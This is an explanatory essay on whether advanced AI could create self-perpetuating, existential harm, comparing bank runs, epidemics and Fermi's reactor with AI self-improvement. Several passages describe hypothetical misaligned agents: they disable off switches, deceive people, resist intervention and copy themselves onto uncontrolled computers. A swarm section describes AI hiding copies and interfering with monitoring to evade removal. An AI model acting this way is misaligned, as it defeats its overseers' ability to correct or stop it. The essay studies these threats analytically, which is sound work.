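# Self-perpetuating risk from advanced AI and the case that it could become existential

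## Systemic risk and existential risk

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might cause a kind of harm that keeps itself going and becomes harder to stop. Some researchers fear that such a process could end in human extinction or another equally permanent loss. This fear combines two older ideas. Systemic risk, a term from banking, is the risk that a whole system breaks down, usually because failures spread between its connected parts. Existential risk, a term from philosophy, is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its future prospects. Writers on AI use both terms, sometimes for the same events, although a disaster can be one without being the other.

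### Systemic risk in finance

Economists have never agreed on exactly what systemic risk is. Kaufman and Scott (2003), in *What Is Systemic Risk, and Do Bank Regulators Retard or Contribute to It?*, define it as the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts". They found three uses of the term in the literature on banking. Some economists mean a single big shock that hits most of the economy at nearly the same moment and need not spread from bank to bank. Others mean a chain reaction in which Bank A defaults on a debt to Bank B, the loss exceeds B's capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses), and B then defaults on a debt to Bank C. A third group means what Kaufman and Scott call a common shock, in which one bank fails and depositors and lenders pull their money out of any bank that looks similar, before they know whether it is sound.

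In *Systemic Risk*, Schwarcz (2008) compared several competing definitions of the term and found that they shared only a trigger event followed by a chain of bad economic consequences. Under Schwarcz's own definition, a shock must cause either the failure of a series of markets or institutions or a series of large losses to financial institutions, and capital must become more expensive or scarcer as a result. A string of hedge-fund failures would not meet this definition if companies could still borrow as before.

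The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), which set up the European Systemic Risk Board to oversee the financial system as a whole, leaves the chain out of its definition of systemic risk. The current wording, from a 2019 amendment, covers any risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm both the working of the internal market and the real economy of the Union or a member state. None of these definitions requires the damage to last.

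### A bank run, from first withdrawal to rescue

Banks lend out most of the money that depositors bring them, and Schwarcz notes that the cash they keep is often less than five percent of deposits. Suppose Bank A has $100 million in deposits, $5 million in cash and $101 million in loans, which leaves it $6 million of capital. A rumour spreads that some of the loans are bad, and the first depositors to arrive withdraw all $5 million of the cash. Even if the rumour is false, the queue outside the bank now gives other depositors a reason to join it. To pay the next $32 million of withdrawals, the bank has to sell loans in a hurry. Buyers offer 80 cents on the dollar, so the bank sells $40 million of loans at an $8 million loss, which exceeds its capital and makes it insolvent.

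Bank A still owes $63 million. If its remaining loans also sell at 80 cents on the dollar, its creditors get back about 77 cents on the dollar. One of them is Bank B, which had $10 million on deposit at Bank A and now loses about $2.25 million. If Bank B has $2 million in capital, it fails too and passes losses on to its own creditors. If it has $3 million, it survives, somewhat weaker, and the chain ends there. Kaufman and Scott state the general rule that a shock travels down the chain only if losses exceed capital at each bank. Bank B's depositors may still panic and withdraw their money in the meantime, whatever its accounts show, though some of that money comes back once people have worked out which banks are sound.

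A rescue can stop one bank's failure from spreading to others. When Continental Illinois, then the seventh-largest bank in the United States, failed in mid-1984, nearly 2,300 other banks had deposits there or had lent it money. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures US bank deposits, protected every creditor in full, and no other bank lost anything. Congressional staff calculated that without that protection, a loss of 60 cents on the dollar, more than ten times the actual figure, would have made 27 other banks insolvent, while a loss of ten cents would have bankrupted none.

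Kaufman and Scott conclude from this and similar cases that there is little if any US evidence of one bank's failure bringing down solvent banks. They were writing five years before the crisis of 2008, and the record is more contested than they allow. About two thousand US banks failed each year from 1930 to 1933. Schwarcz cites one study that blames contagion and chains of illiquidity for between a third and a half of bank failures in those years, and another that blames mostly the banks' own weaknesses. But the dispute is about how far such failures spread. Nobody on either side thinks they spread for ever. Banks have been around for hundreds of years and have survived many such crises, as Kaufman points out in *How Real Is the Risk of a Massive Banking Collapse?*

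Finance has self-reinforcing loops. In 1998 the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly defaulted after Russia stopped paying its bonds. The president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York later told Congress that a vicious cycle might have followed, in which frightened investors sell, prices move against everyone who holds similar assets, and the losses force more sales. The Federal Reserve brokered a settlement of the fund's debts before that could happen. Feedback alone therefore does not make a risk unusual. It also matters whether someone outside the loop can still break it, as the Federal Reserve could in 1998.

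### AI as an ordinary systemic risk

Suppose that several hundred employers screen job applications with the same AI model, and that the model wrongly marks down anyone who has taken a career break. An applicant rejected by one prejudiced recruiter can try another firm, but an applicant the model marks down gets the same result at all of these employers. No employer notices a problem, because its competitors are making the same choices. This is a systemic failure by most definitions, but an ordinary one, because the error does not cause further errors. When the developer corrects the model, the wrongful rejections stop everywhere at once, although the people already turned away still need a remedy.

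The example is adapted from *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, in which Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) imagine a leading language model spreading the same bias through hiring, lending and content moderation. They call such dependence on one model a monoculture. They draw on definitions from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems to identify four dimensions of systemic risk. The first is scale and scope, meaning that the harm reaches a large part of a system. The second is collective harm, meaning damage beyond the sum of individual losses, as when an institution stops doing its job. The third is potential irreversibility, and the fourth is complexity, meaning interactions that make the spread of a failure hard to predict or contain.

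Hacker and colleagues also distinguish four levels at which AI can produce systemic risk:

- a single model on which many organisations depend, as in the hiring example;
- several models that fail together because they share training data or design, for instance when financial firms' models all react to a market shock in the same way and make it worse;
- a model built into a large online platform, where they cite the chatbot Grok, which produced intimate images of people without their consent, at scale, on the social network X;
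- a model built into an institution, such as crime-forecasting software that carries old biases into decisions about where to send police.

Two parts of this framework come close to addressing harm that sustains itself. It lists irreversibility among its dimensions, and its platform level includes feedback loops, such as recommendation algorithms that optimize for engagement and leave users in echo chambers. But the four levels sort risks by where they arise, so the same level could include both a failure that a software update ends and one that persists despite every attempt to fix it.

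The EU's AI Act uses the term more broadly, as a legal category for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this usage with the financial one. It reviews 86 papers under the Act's definition and collects 13 categories of risk, including discrimination, environmental damage, loss of control over AI systems and irreversible change to society. A risk can therefore be systemic in this sense whether or not anyone could recover from it.

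### Existential risk

A disaster is existential only if humanity cannot recover from it. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the standard definition of an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). People can recover from an endurable disaster or find ways to cope with it, whereas a terminal one kills its victims or cripples them for good. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a fatal crash is personal and terminal, and a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Bostrom classed worldwide recessions, "even major ones", as endurable, so the worst that a banking crisis normally does is not existential.

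*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) extended the scale of scope to future generations, so an existential catastrophe now had to ruin the prospects of all or almost all of them. Besides extinction, Bostrom counted futures in which humanity survives but stagnates permanently, develops in an irremediably flawed way, or reaches a good position and later loses it for good. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) defines existential risks as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This could happen through extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which nobody recovers, or a dystopia in which civilisation is intact but has no way out. A new dark age, however terrible, would not qualify if it eventually ended.

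Greaves argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that extinction by itself is a poor definition of existential catastrophe. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will cease to support life, so the catastrophe would be dying out early.

A disaster can therefore kill an enormous number of people without being existential. The two world wars and the influenza pandemic of 1918 barely show on a graph of world population. Bostrom borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because only the second prevents everything that later generations might have done. With a world population of about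 eight billion, the first war would leave some 80 million survivors.

Some people will reject Parfit's ranking because it gives great weight to people who do not yet exist. Bostrom's calculations also assume that the value of lives adds up and does not depend on when they are lived. The classification does not require these assumptions, since someone who cares mainly about people now alive can still distinguish permanent losses from temporary ones.

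It is harder to show that a loss would be permanent. Bostrom remarks that one might expect people to rebuild eventually even after a global nuclear war, so an account of permanent collapse has to explain why recovery would not occur. Economists can study thousands of failed banks, but no existential catastrophe has ever happened, and Ord stresses that such risks allow no second chances and so no learning by trial and error. A harmful process that kept working against recovery would explain why a collapse was permanent, and advanced AI could create such a process.

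### The argument about advanced AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An AI agent is a system, usually built around such a model, that plans and takes a series of actions towards a goal, rather than only answering questions as a chatbot does. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend.

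Misaligned agents worry researchers partly because of what they might do to stay in operation. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, argues that controlling its surroundings is often an agent's best strategy for reaching a goal, so a sufficiently capable agent might disable its off switch, deceive people or resist their intervention. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) adds subtler means, such as winning people's trust, acquiring money and forming coalitions with humans and other AI systems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how pressures in the wider system can worsen misalignment by rewarding rushed deployment.

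The argument for existential risk is that advanced AI could start processes that leave people unable to repair the damage, whereas most technological failures, even very large ones, can be repaired. AI systems might do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do more of that research. They might set up working copies of themselves on computers their developers do not control. A misaligned system might stay misaligned despite every attempt to correct it, and competition might make companies and governments so dependent on AI that none of them can give it up. Any of these processes, alone or combined with others, could sustain itself, grow, and weaken the people and institutions that would have to stop it. If one became global and nobody could stop or reverse it, humanity could permanently lose its future prospects, which is what makes a catastrophe existential.

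"Self-perpetuating risk" is not an established term, and no founding text makes this argument in these terms. The contrast with systemic risk presented here draws on work in finance, existential risk, AI safety and law. Existing terminologies divide the subject differently. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) surveys a series of them. Some list systemic risks alongside rogue AI or loss of control, while others refer to structural risks or overreliance. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper on the duty to regulate AI, comes close to the argument when it identifies recursive self-improvement, non-linear growth and rapid scaling as sources of danger.

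The idea closest to self-perpetuating risk is Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risks in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). A decisive risk leads to catastrophe through an open takeover, for example by an uncontrollable superintelligence. An accumulative risk builds up from many smaller harms that wear society down until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. Those smaller harms need not sustain themselves, however, because enough unrelated failures could add up to the same collapse.

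As a working definition, a self-perpetuating risk is the risk of a harmful process that, once begun, creates the conditions for its own continuation or growth without a further push from outside. The process need not be large or long-lasting. The run on Bank A was self-perpetuating because the queue of depositors drew in more depositors, and it ended once the bank had failed.

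## How a self-perpetuating process differs from a cascade

The run on Bank A kept itself going for a while and then stopped. A typical cascade, a chain of failures in which each sets off others, does the same. Counting how many further failures each failure causes helps distinguish these processes from ones that would not stop.

### The reproduction ratio

Epidemiologists call this count the reproduction ratio, or R: the average number of further events of the same kind that one event causes. Suppose that a bank fails and that each failure causes 0.5 others on average. The first failure leads to 0.5 more in the next round and 0.25 in the round after that. The expected total is

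1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

which comes to 2 for R = 0.5. It is 10 for R = 0.9 and 100 for R = 0.99. Britton and Pardoux (2018), in *Stochastic epidemics in a homogeneous community*, derive the same total for a small outbreak of disease. A cascade with R below 1 can therefore do a lot of damage, but it ends even if nobody does anything, because each round is on average smaller than the last.

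When R is above 1, the formula no longer applies, because each round is expected to be larger than the last and the total grows without limit. At R = 1.1, the expected number of failures is fewer than three in the tenth round, about 117 in the fiftieth, and nearly 14,000 in the hundredth. At R = 0.9, the expected number in the fiftieth round is 0.005.

These figures are averages, and a process with R above 1 can still die out early by chance. For R = 1.5, Britton and Pardoux calculate that an outbreak starting from one case dies out 42 percent of the time if everyone is infectious for equally long, and 67 percent of the time in a standard model where the infectious period varies from person to person. A few harmless episodes are therefore weak evidence that R is below 1.

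How fast a process grows depends on both R and how long each round takes. Diekmann, Inaba and Thieme (2025) point out in *Mathematical epidemiology of infectious diseases* that health authorities cannot work out R from how quickly cases are rising unless they also know how long after catching the disease people pass it on.

### The first nuclear chain reaction

On 2 December 1942, a team led by the physicist Enrico Fermi started the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, at the University of Chicago. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms, escape or be absorbed by impurities. The physicists used k for the average number of neutrons in the next round per neutron in the current one, so k is the equivalent of R for neutrons. The Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982) explains that no chain reaction could occur with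 k below 1, and that at first nobody knew whether any arrangement of uranium would bring it above 1.

Fermi's pile of uranium and graphite reached a point where each round of fission produced 1.0006 times as many neutrons as the one before. At that rate the number of neutrons doubles only about every 1,150 rounds, but each round lasted about a tenth of a second on average, so the number doubled every two minutes. The reaction ran for 28 minutes, long enough for 14 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 16,000. Even then the pile produced only half a watt.

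The Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical* describes several ways the team could stop the reaction. Cadmium absorbs neutrons, and one cadmium rod would drop into the pile automatically if the reaction passed a set level. A physicist stood by with an axe to cut the rope that held up another rod, and a "liquid-control squad" was ready to flood the pile with a cadmium solution. Fermi stopped the reaction by ordering a rod back in. R had been above 1 for almost half an hour, but the neutrons had not affected the rods' ability to stop the reaction.

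The margin was still narrow. The reaction grew slowly because a small share of the neutrons emerge with a delay. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an essay on the website of the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that if Fermi had raised k by roughly another 0.65 percent, the reaction would have run away. Fermi knew this in advance and stayed well below that point. The essay also describes a hypothetical case in which an unknown effect pushes k to 1.02 as the reaction intensifies, before anyone can pour in the cadmium, and leaves part of Chicago uninhabitable.

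It concludes that nobody understands AI even a fraction as well as Fermi understood fission. That seems right, and it also limits the comparison. Fermi had a single number to watch and years of measurements behind it, whereas with AI it is often unclear which events to count.

### Why an epidemic with R above 1 stops

An epidemic can stop without intervention. Suppose R is 1.5 in a large population, nobody is immune at first, and everyone who recovers stays immune. Once a third of the population has caught the disease, a third of the contacts that would have spread it are with people who can no longer catch it. Each case then infects an average of only 1.5 × 2/3 = 1 other person. That third is the herd immunity threshold, which in general is 1 − 1/R of the population. Infections continue past the threshold because many people are still infectious, but each case now infects fewer than one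 other person on average.

A short calculation gives the final toll. Let z be the share of the population that eventually catches the disease. Each of these people has infectious contact with R others on average, so over the whole epidemic the average person receives Rz such contacts. If the contacts fall at random, the chance of receiving none is exp(−Rz). This must equal the share who escape infection, 1 − z, and so

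z = 1 − exp(−Rz).

The equation can't easily be rearranged to isolate z, but *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* gives an easy way to solve it by substituting z = 1 into the right-hand side, then repeatedly substituting the result back in. For R = 1.5, the successive values are 0.78, 0.69 and 0.64, and they settle at 0.583. About 58 percent of people therefore catch the disease, which is about 25 percentage points above the herd immunity threshold. According to *Fundamental Bound on Epidemic Overshoot in the SIR Model* (2023), this excess cannot be more than about 30 percentage points in the standard model.

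The epidemic has ended because too few susceptible people remain to sustain it, although 42 percent of the population never caught the disease. Any further case would infect only about 0.63 others on average.

A limit of this kind offers little protection when R is high. At R = 3 the same equation gives 94 percent. In an imaginary dialogue in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, one speaker insists that piling up uranium must be safe because every self-reinforcing process eventually hits a limit, and the other replies that a bullet's speed also has a limit.

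### Three tests

The chain reaction and the epidemic both had R above 1. Fermi's rod stopped one, and a shortage of people to infect stopped the other. A process that would escape both fates has to pass three tests:

1. It sustains itself. Each event causes at least one more on average, without a further push from outside.
2. It renews what it feeds on. The process replaces or enlarges the supply of whatever it needs, so R does not fall as it grows.
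3. It weakens what would stop it. The process damages, evades or outruns the people, institutions or natural checks that could bring R back below 1.

The working definition of a self-perpetuating risk requires a process to pass only the first test, so it includes bank runs. The fear about advanced AI concerns processes that pass all three tests.

A small example shows how much the third can matter. Suppose each copy of a harmful program makes two more, and defenders delete 60 percent of the new copies before they can spread. R is then 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, and one program leads to an expected total of five active copies, including the original. Now suppose the outbreak overwhelms the defenders, and they delete only 40 percent. R rises to 1.2 and the number of copies starts to grow, even though the program itself has not changed. If the program also never ran short of computers, the number of copies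 would grow about 38 times over twenty rounds.

The following table applies the tests to four cases.

| Process | Sustains itself | Renews what it feeds on | Weakens what would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire sale in finance | For a time | No | Partly |
| Epidemic with lasting immunity | For a time | No | Sometimes |
| Invasive species | Yes | Partly | Often |
| Uncontrolled AI system (hypothetical) | If it copies itself faster than people delete it | If it can obtain more computers | If it can evade or disable defences |

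### Fire sales and endogenous risk

Economists have studied processes that pass the first test, using the term "endogenous risk". Danielsson and Shin (2002), in *Endogenous Risk*, apply it to the risk from shocks that are "generated and amplified within the system", as opposed to shocks that arrive from outside.

Their opening example is the Millennium Bridge in London, which began to sway violently within moments of opening in June 2000. People push slightly to the left and right as they walk, and in a crowd these pushes normally cancel out. But once a gust of wind had moved the bridge, people adjusted their stance at the same moment, and their combined push moved it further. In later tests, the movement increased only slightly until 156 people were on the bridge, and ten more made it much worse. The wobble had a threshold, as an epidemic does at R = 1. It was also easy to stop by clearing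 people off the bridge.

Markets have the same kind of loop when traders react to prices and their reactions move prices. Before the stock-market crash of October 1987, investors with around $100 billion followed a strategy called portfolio insurance, which required them to sell as prices fell. In the three trading days before the crash, the market dropped by about 10 percent. The strategy required about $12 billion of sales, but investors had managed only $4 billion, so they still had a large backlog to sell when the market opened on Monday, 19 October. As Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand stress in a later paper, *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, the initial shock still comes from outside the market. Feedback within the market then causes much of the price movement that follows.

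A fire sale is a spiral of forced selling like the one regulators feared in 1998. If every $1 billion of forced sales leads to another $900 million, an initial sale of $1 billion grows to $10 billion in total. Even with R above 1, a fire sale would fail the second test because it could not continue for long. Investors would run out of assets to sell, and low prices would attract buyers with cash.

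It comes closer to passing the third, because falling prices also drain the capital of banks that might otherwise have bought. But regulators and central banks keep their powers. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, British regulators suspended for several weeks a rule requiring life insurers to show they could survive a further 25 percent fall in the market. The rule was meant to keep insurers safe, but in a falling market it could have forced them all to sell shares at once.

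AI could make such crises faster and more likely. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, model a market that breaks if the share of investors who flee exceeds the share it can withstand. Investors flee whenever the market's resilience, measured by that second share, is below a critical level:

(c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ]

Here c is the cost of staying invested, b is the payoff from staying if no crisis occurs, p is the chance that a human trader gets out in time, and μ is the proportion of traders that are AI systems, which always get out in time. If c/b = 0.6 and p = 0.5, the critical level is 0.3 with only human traders and 0.6 with only AI traders. A market that could survive half its investors leaving would therefore hold if all the traders were human and collapse if they were all AI systems.

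Danielsson and Uthemann expect crises that once took days or weeks could unfold in minutes or hours, too fast for human supervisors. Speed can therefore weaken supervision as a brake on a crisis, even when nothing attacks it. They propose that authorities respond with their own AI systems and automatic emergency facilities, which would act as fast as the crisis if they work. If they fail, the financial crisis would be severe, but the forced selling would still end when the sellers had nothing left to sell.

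### Harm that spreads

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, distinguish instead between localized harm, which does not spread, and propagating harm, which causes irreversible and widespread damage. They class accidents at nuclear power stations as local, at least while the world has few stations, because the damage stays far below global scale. Their concern is ruin, a loss that allows no recovery, as when a gambler has nothing left to bet. Where global ruin is possible, they want precaution to replace cost-benefit analysis.

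Oceans, mountains and differences in climate once kept most shocks within one region, but transport and trade have since connected these regions. Taleb and colleagues give pandemics, invasive species and financial crises as examples of shocks that can now spread worldwide. The three differ greatly in what happens after they spread.

An epidemic that leaves its survivors immune slows its own spread. A very deadly disease does too, because hosts who die quickly have little time to infect anyone. Some diseases persist for generations because births keep adding people who have never had them. In the simplest models, such a disease settles at a level where each case causes one other on average. The disease does not produce the new hosts, so the birth rate limits how common it can be.

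Diseases and their carriers can also weaken the defences against them. Diekmann and colleagues recount how a campaign from 1946 to 1951 eliminated malaria from Sardinia, largely by using massive amounts of the insecticide DDT. The same method had problems elsewhere. DDT did so much environmental harm that countries gradually banned it in the 1970s, and mosquitoes developed resistance to it. The resistance arose without any plan, because DDT killed the vulnerable mosquitoes and the others bred. A process can therefore pass the third test without intelligence or hostility, although both would presumably help.

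An invasive species comes closer to passing all three. Each plant or animal can leave more than one surviving descendant, and the soil or prey it lives on partly renews itself. The newcomer may also eat or crowd out the species that would have held it back. Taleb and colleagues raise the further problem that nobody can separate genetically modified crops from wild plants once the two have crossbred. They conclude that these crops carry a risk of global ruin. The spread of a gene is not enough to support that conclusion, because a gene can spread everywhere without doing harm. Even a harmful invader eventually fills the habitat that suits it, and the sea or the climate often keeps it from going further.

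### An uncontrolled AI system

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies devoted more time to safeguards. Veiga (2026) reported the warning for the Associated Press in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate*. No such takeover has happened, but we can work out what such a swarm would need to pass the tests.

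A swarm would first have to set up new copies faster than people removed old ones. If it spread only by breaking into badly secured computers, their owners would repair the weaknesses, and the supply of vulnerable machines would shrink, as the number of uninfected people does in an epidemic. It would do better on the second test if it could earn or steal money and rent computers, since its growth would then pay for more growth. To pass the third, it might hide spare copies, interfere with monitoring, or change its methods after each failed attempt to remove it. It might also run on systems people were reluctant to switch off. A swarm with only some of these abilities would behave more like an epidemic or a computer virus than like a permanent threat.

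AI might make it harder for society to correct its mistakes even if no system escaped. In *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) extend the idea of an endogenous shock to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. They think the main danger is that it would amplify human power and contradictions. Societies have survived with inconsistent values and rules partly because events moved slowly enough to leave a margin for error, and in their view such AI would remove that margin. This argument concerns only the third test. Having less time to correct mistakes makes any growing process more dangerous, but it does not by itself make mistakes multiply.

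### The objection that the difference is one of degree

A specialist in systemic risk might answer that the field already covers all of this. The Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics explains systemic risk through feedback. One agent's distress changes its behaviour, which causes distress to others and can start a vicious cycle. The Centre even uses the Millennium Bridge as its example. The field also covers irreversibility. Hacker and colleagues include it among their dimensions of systemic risk, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists the irreversible lock-in of present-day values as a systemic risk from AI. If systemic risks can already feed on themselves and last forever, a self-perpetuating risk may just be a severe systemic risk.

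Much of this is true. R is a continuous quantity, and a cascade with R = 0.99 looks very much like a process with R = 1.01 for a long time. In the fiftieth round, the expected number of failures is 0.6 for the cascade and 1.6 for the other process, a difference that chance could easily hide. Renewal and the weakening of brakes are also matters of degree. The tests don't separate systemic risks from another group of risks either, because most processes that passed all three would also be systemic risks.

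A small difference in R can still lead to very different outcomes. The cascade at 0.99 stops after an expected total of 100 failures, while the process at 1.01, unless it dies out early, grows until something lowers R. The second and third tests concern whether anything will lower it.

A definition of systemic risk can include both feedback and irreversibility and still leave open whether the harm destroys the means of stopping it. Feedback can make a harm grow, but that growth may soon exhaust itself, as in the fire sale. Damage can be permanent without any self-sustaining process, as after the impact of a large asteroid. And a self-sustaining process can still be stopped, as Fermi's pile could be with one rod.

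The answer matters most when people respond late. If R is below 1, the damage will have stopped growing by then or will stop soon. In an epidemic, delay lets more people become infected, up to a limit that depends on R and the size of the population. But if a process passes all three tests, it grows and the defences weaken during the delay, so a remedy that would have worked in the first week may fail in the tenth. Correcting the original fault, which was enough for the biased hiring model, may not help by then either. For example, closing the security hole through which an AI system escaped would not stop the copies it had already made.

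## AI that does the research to improve AI

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, and Good thought the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises the version common in science fiction, where AI becomes "godlike nearly instantaneously" after it passes a certain threshold.

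Good's argument explains why such a loop might exist, but doesn't show that it would be fast. Researchers now call this loop recursive self-improvement, and AI companies are trying to build it.

In one cycle, a company might have its best model write code, run experiments and analyse the results. Its researchers could then test more ideas each month, so they would find better training methods and data sooner. The company would use these to train a new model that works faster and takes over some tasks the old one could not do. The next cycle would then be quicker, unless the remaining improvements had become much harder to find.

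People still take part in each of these steps. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, divides the research work of a frontier AI company into over sixty tasks and rates how far current AI automates each one on a scale from 0 to 5. The tasks that AI cannot do limit how fast the research can go. If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go ten times as fast, but no faster until AI took over some of the last tenth.

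### Whether each doubling comes sooner

A simple model shows when the loop would speed up. Let r be the number of times software capability doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. Capability can mean efficiency, in which case it doubles when a company gets the same performance from half the computing power. Suppose that AI does all the research, works at a speed proportional to its capability, and runs on a fixed amount of hardware.

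For capability to double, cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But AI now does research twice as fast, so each doubling takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. If r is 2, this comes to 0.71, and if r is 0.7, it comes to 1.35. The table shows how long the first five doublings take when the first one takes 12 months.

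| Doubling | Months if r = 2 | Months if r = 1 | Months if r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 8.5 | 12 | 16.2 |
| Third | 6.0 | 12 | 21.7 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 12 | 29.3 |
| Fifth | 3.0 | 12 | 39.4 |
| Total | 33.7 | 60 | 118.5 |

After five doublings, capability is 32 times its starting level in all three columns. The next five doublings would take six months at r = 2, but nearly 44 years at r = 0.7.

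At r = 2 the doubling times form a shrinking series, like the rounds of a cascade with R below 1, and add up to 12/(1 − 0.71), or about 41 months. Taken literally, the model gives infinitely many doublings by then, which is impossible because there must be some limit to how much a fixed set of computers can do. The result means that progress keeps speeding up until it reaches a limit the model leaves out.

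Like the reproduction ratio R, r has a threshold at 1. When r is below 1, capability still grows, but each doubling takes longer than the last, whereas a cascade with R below 1 dies out.

### Estimates of r

Published estimates fall both above and below 1. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. At the bottom of the range, each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last, so the loop soon slows sharply. At 1.2 it takes 0.89 times as long, and at the top 0.6 times, so the loop speeds up with each doubling.

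The range is wide partly because nobody has a good measure of research effort. Epoch AI estimates that each year developers need about one-sixth of the computing power they needed the year before to reach the same capability, which is about 2.6 doublings of efficiency a year. If cumulative research effort doubled once a year over the same period, r would be 2.6. If it doubled twice a year, r would be 1.3, and if three times, about 0.9.

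Effort includes both researchers' work and the computing power they use for experiments. Companies expanded the two together, so it is hard to tell from the record how much each contributed, or what would have happened if computing power had stayed fixed. The value of r may also fall over time as researchers use up the easier ideas, and an estimate based on the past few years would then be too high for the next few.

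The model's other assumption, that research speed is proportional to capability, is also questionable. When an AI becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many copies of it, but two mediocre researchers don't necessarily get as much done as one who is twice as good.

### How much AI speeds up research now

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In September 2026 it estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings for this estimate, so it is weak evidence of the exact share. It is stronger evidence that the share rose sharply, unless the models' standards changed over those six months.

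Counts of code are more objective but harder to interpret. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, estimated what the eightfold increase means for research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps only with coding, a standard economic formula implies that AI multiplies each researcher's output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8. That figure barely changes if coding and other work can replace each other more or less easily than the formula assumes. It would be lower if AI writes longer code for the same job or if researchers now write code that hardly matters, and Kwa's central guess is about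 2.5.

Research also needs computing power, which coding agents don't supply. Kwa uses another researcher's estimate that the overall speed of research depends on researchers' output to the power 0.55 and computing power to the power 0.45. A 2.8-fold increase in researchers' output then makes research as a whole about 1.8 times as fast (2.8^0.55).

METR also sent staff into Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate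 as 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

This estimate depends on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing them gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the result to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of it. That would put AI's contribution close to the 1.8 from Kwa's formula, though both figures are rough. Readers cannot check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

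In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the main indicators in the private version of that report.

Even a reliable factor of two would show only that AI speeds up research at one company. That is not enough to determine r, because the next doubling might still take longer than the last. New techniques invented by people can also change the pace. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

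### What happens when AI does a whole project

AI is already better than people at some narrow research tasks. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

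In another experiment, Anthropic had a team of Claude agents work on an open problem in AI safety, which is how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of zero meant the strong model did no better than the weak one, and 100 percent meant it did as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 percent in roughly a week. The agents reached 97 percent after a total of 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

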